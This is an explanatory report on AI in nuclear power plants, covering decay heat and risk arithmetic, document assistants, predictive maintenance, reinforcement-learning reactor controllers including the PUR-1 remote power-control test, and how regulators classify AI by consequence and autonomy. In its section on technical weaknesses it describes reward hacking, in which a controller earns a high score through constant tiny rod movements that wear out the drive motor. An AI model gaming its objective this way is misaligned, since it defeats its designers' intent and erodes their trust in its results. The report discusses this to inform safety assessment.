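# AI failure in nuclear plants: weighing consequences against technical vulnerability

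## What can go wrong at a nuclear plant, and where is AI used there?

A nuclear power plant splits uranium atoms, boils water with the heat, and sends the steam through a turbine to make electricity. Nuclear engineers have experimented with artificial intelligence (AI) for decades, and plants now use some of it in their everyday work. How much risk an AI system adds depends on two things that are easily confused: how bad the outcome would be if the system failed, and how likely it is to fail, whether by accident or through an attack. An assistant that is easy to fool but can only misquote a manual may pose less risk than a very reliable controller that moves control rods. Telling the two cases apart takes some knowledge of how reactor accidents happen.

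### Decay heat and the layers of protection

Shutting down a reactor stops the chain reaction within seconds. It does not stop the heat. Splitting atoms leaves unstable fragments in the fuel, and these go on decaying and giving off heat for years, whatever the operators do. A standard approximation for this decay heat, due to the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner, is

P(t) / P₀ ≈ 0.0622 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

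where P₀ is the power before shutdown, t the seconds since shutdown, and T the seconds the reactor had been running. After a year of operation this gives about 6% of full power one second after shutdown, 1% after an hour and 0.4% after a day. Those percentages sound harmless until one applies them to a large reactor, which produces around 3,000 megawatts of heat. A day after shutdown it still makes about 13 megawatts, enough to boil away some 20 tonnes of water an hour.

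If nobody replaces that water, the fuel overheats, its metal cladding reacts with steam, and eventually the fuel melts. Engineers call this core damage, and it happened at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. The three operating reactors shut down correctly when the earthquake struck, but the tsunami then knocked out the power needed for cooling, and all three cores melted.

Designers organize a plant around three safety functions: control the chain reaction, cool the fuel, and contain the radioactivity. For each function they provide several independent layers of protection, an approach called defense in depth, so that no single failure causes an accident. The fuel sits in sealed metal tubes, inside a thick steel vessel, inside a containment building. The cooling system has backup pumps, and the pumps have backup power. But layers that are meant to fail separately can fail together if they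 share a vulnerability. This is called a common-cause failure, and it happened at Fukushima, where one flood disabled several backup generators.

### From a turbine trip to a number

An ordinary disturbance at a pressurized water reactor, the most common type, might start with a generator fault that trips the turbine, slamming its steam valves shut. The reactor is still producing heat at full power and the steam has lost its usual outlet, so the protection system trips the reactor too. It cuts the current to the latches that hold the control rods, and the rods drop into the core, leaving only decay heat. Steam bypasses the turbine and goes to the condenser, and auxiliary feedwater pumps start up to keep water in the steam generators, the large heat exchangers that carry heat away from the reactor. The disturbance nearly always ends there, and the plant is running again within days.

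If the auxiliary pumps do not start, the operators can try to restore the main feedwater pumps. If that fails, they can inject water straight into the reactor and let the hot water and steam out through a relief valve. Core damage follows only if all of these fail.

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a model of many such sequences, with a frequency for each starting event and a probability for each failure after it. Some illustrative numbers show the arithmetic. Let auxiliary feedwater fail once in 10,000 demands (its probability of failure on demand), let the operators fail to restore main feedwater one time in 10, and let the last resort fail one time in 10. Then

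1/10,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000,000

is the conditional core damage probability: the chance of core damage once the trip has happened. With one trip a year, this sequence contributes one in a million per year to the plant's core damage frequency (CDF), the estimated number of core damage accidents per reactor per year. The full CDF is the sum over all sequences, including pipe breaks, fires and loss of grid power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses one in 10,000 per year as its benchmark.

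AI errors can raise both the number of trips and the chance that a trip leads to core damage. A faulty monitoring tool that prompts operators to shut down needlessly adds trips. One extra trip a year doubles the contribution of this sequence, though each trip is no more dangerous than before. A faulty maintenance tool can make each trip more dangerous by leaving a worn pump in service. Common-cause failure matters a great deal here. The figure of 1 in 10,000 might come from two pumps that each fail independently one time in 100. If both pumps always fail together, because the same learned model assessed both and missed the same defect, the conditional core damage probability rises a hundredfold, to 1 in 100.

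### How a learned model differs from ordinary plant software

Conventional plant software follows rules that engineers wrote, so when it has a bug, an engineer can trace it to a line of code and fix that line. Today's reactor control systems are typically classical controllers, often of the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) type, according to *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Augment Conventional PID Control*. A PID controller compares the measured power with the target and corrects according to the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. With only the proportional part, the rule is Δs = K × (target power − actual power), where Δs is how far to move the rod and K is a single number that an engineer chose and can justify. A learned model gets its behavior from training on data. Engineers pick its general structure, and an optimization procedure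 then adjusts thousands or billions of internal numbers until the outputs match the examples or earn a high score. Nobody chooses those numbers one by one, and reading them explains very little about the model's behavior. *Application of artificial intelligence technologies and machine learning for nuclear power plants* (Håkansson and Blackett, 2025), a review for the Swedish nuclear regulator, lists this "black box" character among the main obstacles to using such methods for nuclear safety.

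### Accidents and attacks

Nuclear engineers use "safety" for protection against accidental failure and "security" for protection against deliberate harm. The same fault can be a problem of either kind, depending on its cause. A temperature reading may be wrong because a sensor drifted or because an intruder changed it, and a pump controlled by that reading responds the same way in both cases.

Security analysts break the problem into threat, vulnerability and consequence. A threat is an adversary with the intent and means to attack, quantified as the probability that someone attempts an attack. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets the system fail, quantified as the probability that an attempt succeeds. The consequence is the harm that follows, up to core damage and a release of radiation. For accidents, decades of operating records supply many of the numbers that a probabilistic risk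 assessment (PRA) needs. Attacks are harder to count. They also break the assumption that failures aren't timed to do the most harm, because an attacker can wait until the backup pump is disassembled for repair.

### Document assistants

Document search software has the least direct influence on machinery of any AI used in nuclear plants. *What Does Fleetwide AI Actually Mean for the U.S. Nuclear Industry?* (Patel, 2026) points out that plants have accumulated decades of operating experience, technical research and regulatory guidance. Staff have to find the relevant information in this material, and AI assistants for this work, such as NIVA, have spread widely enough that the US industry now discusses AI as a fleetwide matter.

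*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes an AI assistant for PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. When a user types a question in plain English, the software searches a curated collection of operator logs, technical specifications and procedures, then passes the relevant passages to a language model, which writes an answer. The screen shows the answer beside the source excerpts and a trace of the intermediate steps, so a careful user can check it. In one demonstration, the question was about the reactor's interlocks, the devices that block an action unless certain conditions hold. The assistant cannot act on an interlock itself, but a wrong answer could lead a person who believes it to do so.

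Language software also processes incident reports in bulk. Theos and colleagues cite the US utility Exelon, which trained a language model on past reports to identify how equipment fails.

### Predictive maintenance and anomaly detection

Other software monitors the machinery itself. In predictive maintenance, a model uses measurements such as vibration and temperature, along with records of past failures, to estimate when a part will need attention. Maintenance staff can then repair a pump only when its condition calls for it. Anomaly detection needs fewer examples of failure, which is useful because the nuclear industry has few. In one common design, a model is trained on normal data to reproduce the readings it receives. If it reproduces new readings poorly, they probably do not resemble normal operation, and the software raises an alarm.

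The International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-affiliated nuclear body, counts condition monitoring with neural networks, fault diagnosis and condition-based maintenance among the "classic examples" of machine learning for reactors. Its *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, published in September 2025, includes more recent applications, such as monitoring the health of structures and automating the inspection of parts without damaging them. But the agency writes that the industry still needs a concerted effort to bring AI from research and development into the field. Håkansson and Blackett add that most earlier applications suited only specific, detailed scenarios, and that engineers lack guidance on which algorithm to use for which job. A published application is therefore not necessarily in use at a plant.

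Nor does every anomaly detector contain a learned model. The Purdue team's software includes a Kalman filter, a decades-old method that predicts the next measurement from equations of reactor physics. It computes

g = ν² / S

for a single signal, where ν is the gap between prediction and measurement and S is the variance that the filter expects in that gap. If the physics and the noise are as the engineers assumed, g exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time in normal operation, so 3.84 serves as an alarm threshold. At one check a second, 5% still means more than 4,000 false alarms a day, which is one good reason for the team's option of adding up alarms over time before anyone reacts. The useful contrast is in where the error rate comes from. For the Kalman filter an engineer derives it from stated assumptions and then checks whether they hold. For most learned detectors it comes out of testing alone,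 and it holds only as far as the test data resemble the plant.

Monitoring software, like the document assistants, affects the plant through people's decisions, but with fewer steps in between. If a maintenance team skips a pump inspection because the software rated the pump "healthy", that decision affects how likely the pump is to start when the plant needs it.

### Control: mostly simulators

AI that moves reactor controls remains a research subject in the United States, partly because most American reactors still run on analog controls. Purdue University's PUR-1, which went digital in 2019, is the only reactor the NRC has licensed with an all-digital instrumentation and control system. Purdue's *At the nation’s only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026) describes digital technology at other US reactors as mostly limited to sensors. Interest in AI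 control comes largely from developers of small reactors and microreactors, who would like to oversee many units from one distant control room.

Much of the research uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions, usually in a simulator, and training favors the actions that earn a higher score. *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested learned controllers on a simulated reactor with increasing random noise in its power measurements. They kept errors lower than a PID controller did, with less control effort. This result is useful because real sensors are noisy, but the noise followed a bell curve, unlike the errors from a stuck sensor or a forged signal.

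*Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025) reports that a learned model choosing control-rod movements in a simulator had a 95th-percentile error 16 times smaller than the PID baseline's. The baseline was weak because the simulator's interface allowed only a one-shot command. The "PID" controller was therefore just the proportional rule given earlier, and it could not make corrections based on the result, which is most of what a PID controller is for. The learned model does appear to have picked up different strategies for different situations, but the factor of 16 does not measure its advantage over the controllers that plants use.

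Other groups keep more of the conventional machinery. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Augment Conventional PID Control* leaves the PID controller in place and adds a learned signal to it during difficult changes of power. Chatzidakis (2026), associate director of the Purdue reactor, describes a semi-autonomous design that divides the work further:

1. Learned models identify what state the reactor is in and check the sensor readings for anomalies.
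2. Fixed rules restrict the control actions under consideration.
3. Another learned model predicts what each remaining action would do.
4. A scoring system built on fuzzy logic rates the predicted outcomes, rules out any action that would exceed a safety constraint, and picks the best of the rest.

An error in the first step could still cause errors in everything after it, and a safety check on a predicted outcome is only as reliable as the prediction. The fixed rules in the second step do not depend on the forecast, which is presumably why they were included.

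Purdue also took part in a remote-control demonstration with the University of New Mexico, described in the latter's *Testing and Demonstration of Remote and Autonomous Control Architecture* (2026). The reactor in New Mexico was a simulation of a planned sodium-cooled microreactor, so no radioactive material was at risk.

### The Purdue power-control test

In July 2026 the research moved to a real reactor, PUR-1. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) announced that the laboratory, the University of Illinois and Purdue had adjusted the reactor's power remotely and automatically, in real time. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reported what is almost certainly the same test on September 23.

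The test linked supercomputers in Idaho, the reactor in Indiana and a Microsoft cloud service in Virginia. Software calculated movements for an auxiliary rod and sent the commands to Indiana, where the rod moved without anyone on site touching the controls. The aim was only to smooth out small fluctuations and hold the power steady.

The team first used an ordinary digital control loop, then made it more autonomous with a reinforcement learning model. Accounts of that model differ slightly. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) describes it as simulating the reactor's physics, while Idaho National Laboratory describes it as running inside simulation software. The laboratory's account is first-hand and fits better with how reinforcement learning normally works. Its announcement includes no figures for how closely either stage held the target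 power, so there is no way to tell whether the learned model performed better than the ordinary loop.

The hardware matters more for risk than the algorithm does. Theos and colleagues describe PUR-1's auxiliary rod as indium foil in a sealed plastic container. A small motor moves it up and down in the reactor pool, which slightly changes the chain reaction. The rod belongs to a separate testbed with its own controller. The reactor's control system sends data out through a one-way link, so outside software can send commands to the testbed but not to the reactor's three control rods. PUR-1's safety systems kept full authority throughout the July test.

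PUR-1 is also tiny, with a total output roughly equal to that of 10 microwave ovens, and natural circulation of the pool water cools it. Assuming about a kilowatt per oven, its decay heat just after shutdown is around 600 watts. Failure to remove decay heat destroyed three reactors at Fukushima, but that danger barely exists at PUR-1. This makes it a good place to try out an AI controller, but the test reveals almost nothing about what a failed controller could do to a power reactor.

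Speed is a practical weak point of remote control. The Purdue software has to finish each cycle, from measurement to response, in under a second. In separate tests, encrypting and transmitting up to 2,000 signals took about 390 milliseconds on average, or about two-fifths of that second, before any model had run. Detailed physics simulations are far too slow, taking about two hours for the behavior of neutrons and 8.6 hours for heat and flow, so the team trains fast learned models to stand in for them. This role for AI is less visible than moving a control rod, but possibly more important. A controller that relies on such a model acts on an estimate of the reactor's state, and in conditions that the training runs did not cover, that estimate may be wrong with no obvious sign of error.

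### Plans

The Purdue test also served the Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy program whose aims include using AI to speed up nuclear design, licensing, construction and operation. Microsoft has committed $60 million to the program, and *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026) reports that the partnership covers both automated reactor control and licensing paperwork. Those goals are at opposite ends of the range, and success with paperwork would be little evidence of readiness for control. China's plan is broader. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented ADANES, an accelerator-driven reactor system. *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) quotes a China Daily report that the system would have AI built in from design and commissioning through operation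 and maintenance.

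## How do regulators rank AI systems by the consequence of failure?

Nuclear uses of AI range from searching old manuals to moving a control rod, and no regulator has enough staff to examine them all equally closely. In September 2024, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the NRC proposed a way to sort them. Their joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024), is neither a requirement nor official guidance. If one of the three regulators accepts a use of AI, the other two may still refuse it.

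### The four-region chart

The proposal centers on a chart with two axes. The vertical axis is how much an AI failure could affect safety or security. The horizontal axis is autonomy, from software that informs or assists a person to software that acts under supervision or with almost no human involvement. Splitting each axis in two gives four regions.

An autonomous system, as the term is used here, can respond to situations that nobody programmed it for. A protection system that trips the reactor when pressure passes a set limit is only automatic, because it follows a fixed rule.

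The regulators describe the regions mostly in general terms, so the examples in this table are inferences from those descriptions.

| Region | Effect of a failure | Who acts on the output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Little or none | A person | NIVA, a document assistant |
| Two | Little or none | The software | The learned controller at PUR-1 |
| Three | Could be serious | A person, after checking it | ACE, a tool for arranging fuel |
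| Four | Could be serious | The software, with no time for a check | A learned controller on a power reactor (research only) |

According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), Atomic Canyon launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) in August for commercial plants that belong to industry bodies such as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. A wrong answer about a routine document wastes someone's time, but one about a safety limit could do more harm, so NIVA belongs in region one for only some of the questions people ask it.

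The PUR-1 controller acted by itself, but on a reactor too small for a failure to do much harm. The same controller, with the same code, would move to region four on a 3,000-megawatt reactor, because the chart ranks each installation of an AI model rather than the model itself.

ACE is a Westinghouse machine-learning tool for planning where each fuel assembly goes in the core. The company presented it at an NRC symposium in March 2025, according to the agendas in NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops*. Plants typically refuel every 18 to 24 months, replacing part of the fuel and rearranging the rest. A bad arrangement could concentrate too much power in a few assemblies and damage them, but engineers can check a proposed arrangement with conventional physics software before anyone moves fuel.

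For region four the regulators suggest "AI-optimised control and protection algorithms", and a learned controller on a power reactor would be one.

### Checking before acting

A serious failure is possible in both region three and region four, but a developer needs quite different evidence for each. Some arithmetic shows why. The chance that a bad output reaches the plant is

P(bad output acted on) = P(output is bad) × P(check misses it, given that it is bad)

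Suppose a fuel-arrangement tool proposes an unsafe pattern one time in 10, and the physics software and human reviewers miss one unsafe pattern in 10,000. Then one proposal in 100,000 is unsafe and goes undetected. The tool's mediocre performance hardly matters because the checks catch nearly all of its errors, so a regulator should mostly want evidence about the checks. The CNSC, ONR and NRC accordingly ask for a "robust verification process" in region three, where their main worry is an error that nobody notices.

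The second factor in the formula is easy to get wrong. Learned models used in reactor design often train on the results of physics software. If that software has a flaw, the model may learn it, and a check with the same software will then approve the patterns it should reject. The factor could then rise from one in 10,000 to nearly one. The regulators also point out that a single AI system serving several reactors could lead to a common-cause failure across all of them.

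In region four the second factor is already close to one, because a reviewer who needs an hour cannot stop a rod that moves in a second. The remaining options are to show that the model works properly or to show that sturdier equipment will contain the damage when it does not. Nuclear engineers are far more familiar with the second option, because they have qualified protection systems for decades.

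Explanations of a model's output have the same limit, since a person must have time to read them. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* reports that in 2026, participants in a Nuclear Energy Agency project similarly found that explainability alone was insufficient for uses with higher safety consequences.

The chart's horizontal axis is autonomy, but the regulators say that the key distinction between regions three and four is whether anyone can verify the output in reasonable time. More autonomous systems are usually harder to verify, but not always. An advisory tool in a control room has no autonomy, yet in a fast-moving emergency the operator may have 30 seconds to accept or reject its advice. An AI agent that spends a week designing a backup pump is highly autonomous, but its work is easy to check. Where the two criteria give different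 answers, whether there is time to check the output seems the better guide to what evidence is necessary.

### No numbers, and a glove box

The regulators caution that the chart "does not make claims about how such risk can be quantified". It has no threshold between a minor failure and a serious one, such as a given increase in core damage frequency. It also has no axis for how often the AI fails, so a model that errs every day and one that errs once a century can occupy the same spot.

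A plant can place a system on the chart before anyone knows its failure rate, which is useful because nobody knows that rate for a new learned model. But the chart is not enough to decide whether a particular AI system is worth having, because that depends on how often the system fails and on what happens without it.

The regulators illustrate such a trade-off with a glove box, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle radioactive material through gloves fixed in the wall. An AI-controlled robot could handle the material instead. The robot might damage the cabinet and let material escape, but the regulators write that this risk "may be negligible compared to the benefit of reduced dose to operators".

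Suppose, using invented numbers, that doing the job by hand exposes the workers to a combined 10 millisieverts of radiation a year, and that one breach by the robot, including the cleanup, would expose them to 50. The robot then reduces the total dose as long as it causes fewer than one breach every five years, a standard low enough that many imperfect robots would meet it. But this comparison requires at least a rough failure rate, and the result depends heavily on the cleanup, which is why the regulators advise designers to plan for recovery.

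The regulators are less permissive about high-consequence uses. They write that for some applications, the consequences of failure may be so high that justifying any use of AI would be "very challenging". They also favor the simplest technology that will do the job, because engineers can analyze how simple technology fails.

### Adelard's four levels of autonomy

ONR then commissioned a more detailed treatment from Adelard, a London consultancy. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which appeared in March, divides autonomy into four levels instead of two:

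1. **Information.** The system retrieves or displays facts, and an operator decides what they mean.
2. **Advice.** The system suggests an action or an interpretation, which a person must actively accept.
3. **Limited control.** The system acts by itself within a narrow scope, such as one valve or one setting with a fixed maximum. An operator can step in.
4. **Full autonomy.** The system plans complex sequences of actions across several connected systems, probably with little oversight.

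The split between information and advice is useful because advice is harder to check. An operator can look up a doubtful fact elsewhere, but checking a recommendation means reconstructing the reasons for it, and a learned model may not have reasons that a person could follow. Adelard counts predictive maintenance as advice, so a program that rates a pump "healthy" is making a recommendation even if its screen shows only a number. Information can also mislead by omission, because a reader will find it much harder to notice that a summary has left out the one relevant warning than to spot a wrong figure.

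The PUR-1 controller fits the third level because it moved a single rod of limited effect. At that level, an analyst can at least list the possible errors (output that is too high, too low, too early or too late), but predicting when they will occur remains hard. Small amounts of noise in the input can also make a learned controller's output oscillate when it should hold steady.

At the fourth level, nobody can even list every sequence of actions that the system might plan. Adelard therefore expects full autonomy only where every possible behavior is safe, such as a robot in an enclosed space, and recommends that the industry learn to justify the first three levels before attempting the fourth. Real systems can span more than one level. For example, a chatbot that answers a question and then offers to file a work order has moved from providing information to something near control.

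### Three ways to justify an AI component

Adelard doubts that anyone can currently show an AI component to be as reliable as conventional software, except in the simplest applications. The case for using one must then rest mainly on the system around it. Adelard describes three claims that could support such a case, and a plant may need a different one for each hazard.

The simplest claim is that failure is tolerable, either because the component has no connection to safety or because every output it could produce is safe. An engineer can often ensure the latter with a physical stop on a valve or a cap on a setting. Adelard points out that this argument is limited, because a random number generator behind the same cap would be equally safe. British law requires a reason to install an AI component, and proving that it can do no harm does not provide one.

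Another claim is that the component could cause a hazard, but other parts of the system, automatic or human, will prevent it. This claim fits both of the chart's upper regions, supported by a human check before action in region three and by automatic protection in region four. It suits design software especially well. As Adelard observes, such software can fail most of the time and still be useful, provided that the evaluation afterwards identifies the one good design.

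The remaining claim is that the AI adds some risk but removes a larger one, as in the obvious example of the glove box. This claim relies on the British legal test that risk be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The risk that remains must be tolerable in itself, however large the benefit, and the AI must do better than the alternatives, including ordinary software. Adelard thinks an AI component is unlikely to pass if it brings new ways to fail and improves on existing equipment only slightly and only for some inputs.

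The need to recover a failed robot can also invalidate this claim. If a robot spares workers a small dose but fails where someone must enter a much stronger radiation field to retrieve it, the plant needs far more confidence in the robot than its original task alone would require.

The three claims are more useful to a developer than the chart because they set out what the developer must prove, whereas the chart only roughly indicates how much scrutiny to expect. However, the claims do not specify how much evidence would be enough.

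### How plants already rank their equipment

Nuclear engineers ranked equipment by consequence long before anyone proposed putting a machine-learning model in a plant. British practice assigns each safety function a category from A to C according to its importance, and the equipment that performs it a class from 1 to 3. American practice begins with a legal distinction between "safety-related" equipment, which the plant relies on in the accidents it was licensed to withstand, and all other equipment.

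A US rule, 10 CFR 50.69, lets plants add a second distinction based on probabilistic risk assessment. Equipment in class RISC-1 is safety-related and important to risk. RISC-2 is important but not safety-related, RISC-3 is safety-related but not very important, and RISC-4 is neither. One common measure of importance is the risk achievement worth:

RAW = (CDF if the equipment has certainly failed) / (normal CDF)

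Industry guidance treats a risk achievement worth (RAW) above 2 as a sign of high importance. For example, a plant might have a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year and one reactor trip a year. If auxiliary feedwater is certain to fail, and each of the two remaining defenses fails one time in 10, one trip in 100 leads to core damage. The core damage frequency rises to about 1 in 100 per year, so auxiliary feedwater has a RAW of about 1,000.

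The four-region chart lacks this kind of number, but the number is hard to apply to AI. A risk assessment includes pumps, valves and operators, any of which an analyst can mark as failed, but it normally has no entry for a program that advises the maintenance team to skip an inspection.

The NRC has been working on a bridge between the two. Slides from the NRC (2026) describe a "risk-informed graded approach" to condition monitoring, meaning software that tracks the health of equipment. Four factors determine how much scrutiny such software should get:

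- the RISC class of the equipment that it monitors
- whether it describes the equipment's condition, diagnoses a fault or predicts one
- what a failure would lead to, such as an incorrect action or a malfunction
- whether the technology is proven or novel

Under this approach, software is ranked by the equipment it monitors. A new learned model that predicts failures in a RISC-1 pump would receive close examination, while a display of vibration readings from a RISC-4 fan would receive very little. This makes sensible use of information that plants already have, but the approach has a weakness when one model monitors many pieces of equipment.

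The CNSC, ONR and NRC also suggest classifying an AI tool by asking whether it can introduce a fault, whether it can miss an existing one, and whether someone can verify its output by other means. These questions suit design and maintenance software well, because such software can leave a defect in the plant even if it is never connected to it.

### Gaps in US guidance

American rules on classification, testing and software predate learned models, so the NRC commissioned the Southwest Research Institute, a nonprofit laboratory in Texas, to look for places where the rules do not fit such models. The review began in June 2023 and the report came out in October 2024. The researchers concentrated on regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply with a regulation, because guides are "frequently more detailed than regulations", as they wrote in a passage quoted by Nuclear Engineering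 International.

*AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) describes a review of more than 500 guides that found potential gaps in 71, or about one in seven, and lists the gaps under eight headings. Several gaps arise because the guides were written for plants run by people. "Implied manual actions" covers guidance that implicitly relies on a person to act. "Habitability conditions under autonomous operations" covers requirements that keep a control room fit for its occupants, which make less sense if it has none. The other headings cover testing before startup that might leave out the AI, periodic testing and monitoring afterwards, software for critical applications, special computations, support for radiation safety, and training and human factors.

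The researchers recommended new guidance on data quality, testing that covers rare events, fail-safe design in safety systems, and the documentation of computations and predictions. They also found that existing AI standards from professional societies do not readily fill the gaps.

The NRC describes its framework as "generally sufficient" for AI, with some areas needing clarification. Matt Dennis, the data scientist who led the follow-up, called the regulations "fairly flexible" at a public event covered by Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). But in his September 2025 slides, Dennis noted that without guidance, applicants and evaluators find it difficult to judge whether an application is complete. The NRC has the legal power to review an AI system, but companies have little guidance on what to include in an application, which is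 a substantial gap for a system whose failure could be serious.

Dennis's working group considered nine remedies. It preferred options such as staff desk guides, interim guidance and a single regulatory guide for all kinds of AI. Writing new regulations, revising old guides one by one, relying on industry standards and doing nothing were less popular.

### What the NRC did in 2026

No general rule on AI has followed so far. NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About AI*, last updated in January 2026, says the agency considers AI tools within the activities it already oversees rather than regulating AI as a standalone technology. The most concrete new document is probably a February report on the graded approach to condition monitoring, which applies to tools that watch equipment but not those that control it.

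The NRC has also rehearsed a review with two national laboratories. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes how they prepared and evaluated a mock application for a safety use of machine learning. A draft report on the exercise was on the agenda of a public symposium in March 2026. Such an exercise could show what a complete file looks like, which Dennis found missing.

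By November, the NRC had begun replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications, under an executive order of September 29, 2026. NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the two terms refer to the same technologies. The page lists a steering committee, a September workshop and a strategic plan from 2025 as accomplishments, but not a regulatory guide for AI.

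In March the NRC completed Part 53, a licensing framework for new reactors of any type, which may affect AI more than any document specifically about AI. Nuclear Engineering International (2026) reports that the framework lets designers use risk analysis to determine safety and security requirements. It will therefore matter more whether that analysis properly represents any AI components in the reactor.

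The other change is a draft revision of the licensing guidance for digital upgrades, published for comment on November 20. Under 10 CFR 50.59, a plant can make certain changes without asking the NRC first. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) reports that the draft would remove wording that seems to exclude the reactor protection system and the system that starts emergency equipment from digital changes made this way. The agency says the current wording gives a mistaken impression.

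The report of the draft does not mention AI, but the draft bears on AI because a learned model is software and the systems covered are the highest-consequence ones in the plant. It would be difficult for an operator to use the clearer path to install a learned model without prior approval. The rule still requires a license amendment for any change that more than minimally increases the likelihood of a malfunction in important equipment, or that creates a malfunction with a result nobody has previously analyzed. NEI's *Industry readying for digital upgrades of safety-related instrumentation and control systems* explains that, under the existing guidance, plants use "qualitative assessments" to show that digital equipment is sufficiently unlikely to fail, including by common cause. Those assessments consider design features, the quality of the development process and operating experience. A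 learned model would start with almost no operating experience in a protection system, and its development process would not let anyone trace a requirement to a particular part of the model. The draft therefore mainly helps conventional digital equipment. It would matter for AI if a plant judged a learned model by the standards of ordinary software and concluded that it needed no outside review.

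### Failures that are missing from the list

Every method described here depends on an analyst tracing how a failure could spread from the AI to the plant. The analyst lists the possible paths, estimates how severe the consequences of each would be, and assigns a class based on the worst. Omitting a path can make the class too low but not too high, while a mistake in estimating severity can do either.

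Omissions are also likely. The regulators give the example of a tool with no safety role that reduces turbine maintenance and so causes extra reactor trips. Adelard argues that the problem is general, because many methods of hazard analysis require the analyst to know how each component responds to its inputs and all the ways it can fail, and this information is usually unavailable for a learned model. Sometimes failure has no clear definition, as when a maintenance model recommends an odd but defensible schedule.

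Software can also be ranked too low when several components share one model. Consider a backup system with three pumps, any one of which is enough, each failing independently one time in 100. The same two further defenses stand behind it, and the plant's normal core damage frequency is again 1 in 100,000 per year. With one pump certainly broken, the frequency rises by about a tenth, for a RAW of 1.1, so each pump looks unimportant, as does software ranked by a single pump's RAW. With all three broken, the RAW is about 1,000, which is the relevant figure if one learned model monitors all three pumps and misses the same defect in each.

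Risk analysts' models include common-cause terms for identical pumps. They are less likely to include a term that links a pump, a battery and a valve of different makes in different buildings. If a plant uses one program to assess all three, however, they share a possible cause of failure.

One defense is to assume the model will give its worst possible output, rather than asking how it might err. This works well for a controller with one rod and a fixed range of motion, because an engineer can assume the rod goes to either end of its range at the worst moment and calculate the result without understanding the model. It works badly for software that writes text, because the worst possible sentence can lead a person to do almost anything they have the authority to do.

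An AI tool that drafts paperwork can matter more to safety than its class suggests. At an NRC workshop in September 2025, the company Nuclearn gave a talk on AI for documents prepared under 10 CFR 50.59, the rule on which plant changes need no prior NRC approval. Such a tool would ordinarily rank near the bottom of the chart because an engineer reviews the text it drafts. But if it wrongly concluded that a change to a protection system needed no approval, and the engineer agreed, the plant would make the change without the NRC reviewing it first.

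## What technical weaknesses do learned systems have?

Ranking an AI system by the consequences of its failure does not measure how easily it fails. Learned models have several weaknesses with no close equivalent in a pump or in ordinary software. Most arise because gaps and errors in the training data carry over into the model's behavior. Some cause problems unintentionally, while others matter mainly if someone deliberately exploits them.

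### Incomplete specification

An engineer who writes a trip function for high pressure can specify the correct output for every input (trip above the limit, otherwise do nothing), and a tester can check the software against that specification. Nobody can write such a specification for a model that detects cracks in photographs of concrete, because whether a faint line is a crack or a scratch is a matter of judgment, decided case by case in the training examples. As Adelard points out, the training data are therefore the real specification, and they may differ from what the engineers thought they had asked for. If someone could write a complete specification, ordinary software could probably do the job.

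Errors in a learned model are also hard to repair. There is no faulty line of code to fix, so a developer has to add examples and retrain the model. Retraining can change the model's output for any input, including those it used to get right, so the developer has to repeat all the tests after each repair. Adelard considers it effectively impossible to remove every error.

Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximize a score, which takes the place of a specification. Suppose the designers of a reactor controller score it only on how closely the power stays to its target. Training may then favor constant tiny control rod movements, which keep the power close to its target but wear out the drive motor, because the score does not account for motor wear. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

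### Overfitting

A model overfits when it picks up details of its training data that do not hold elsewhere. Adelard gives the example of a model trained to find abnormalities in X-ray images. If most of the positive cases came from one hospital, the model might instead learn to recognize that hospital's name printed on the images.

The same thing could happen with pumps. Suppose nearly all the vibration records of failing pumps come from one reactor unit, where the sensors pick up a faint electrical hum. The hum then predicts failure very well in the training data, and a model may learn to rely on it. The model will also do well in testing, because developers usually set aside part of the same data for the test. At another unit with quieter sensors, it may rate a failing pump "healthy". Nuclear plants are especially prone to this problem because they have so few failures for a model to learn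 from.

A model can also do well on a test because its training data included the answers. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, had to guard against this when they tested a language model on the NRC's exam in reactor fundamentals. Forty of the 50 questions in each exam came unchanged from a public question bank, and they wanted to train the model on the same bank. They first removed the 711 of its 4,289 questions whose wording matched a test question. Some exam questions were reworded versions of others that stayed in the training data, so the scores may still be slightly too high.

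### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model receives in use and the data it was trained on. It can be sudden, as when a plant replaces a pump with a different make. It can also be gradual, as when a sensor slowly degrades, which is harder to detect because no single reading looks wrong.

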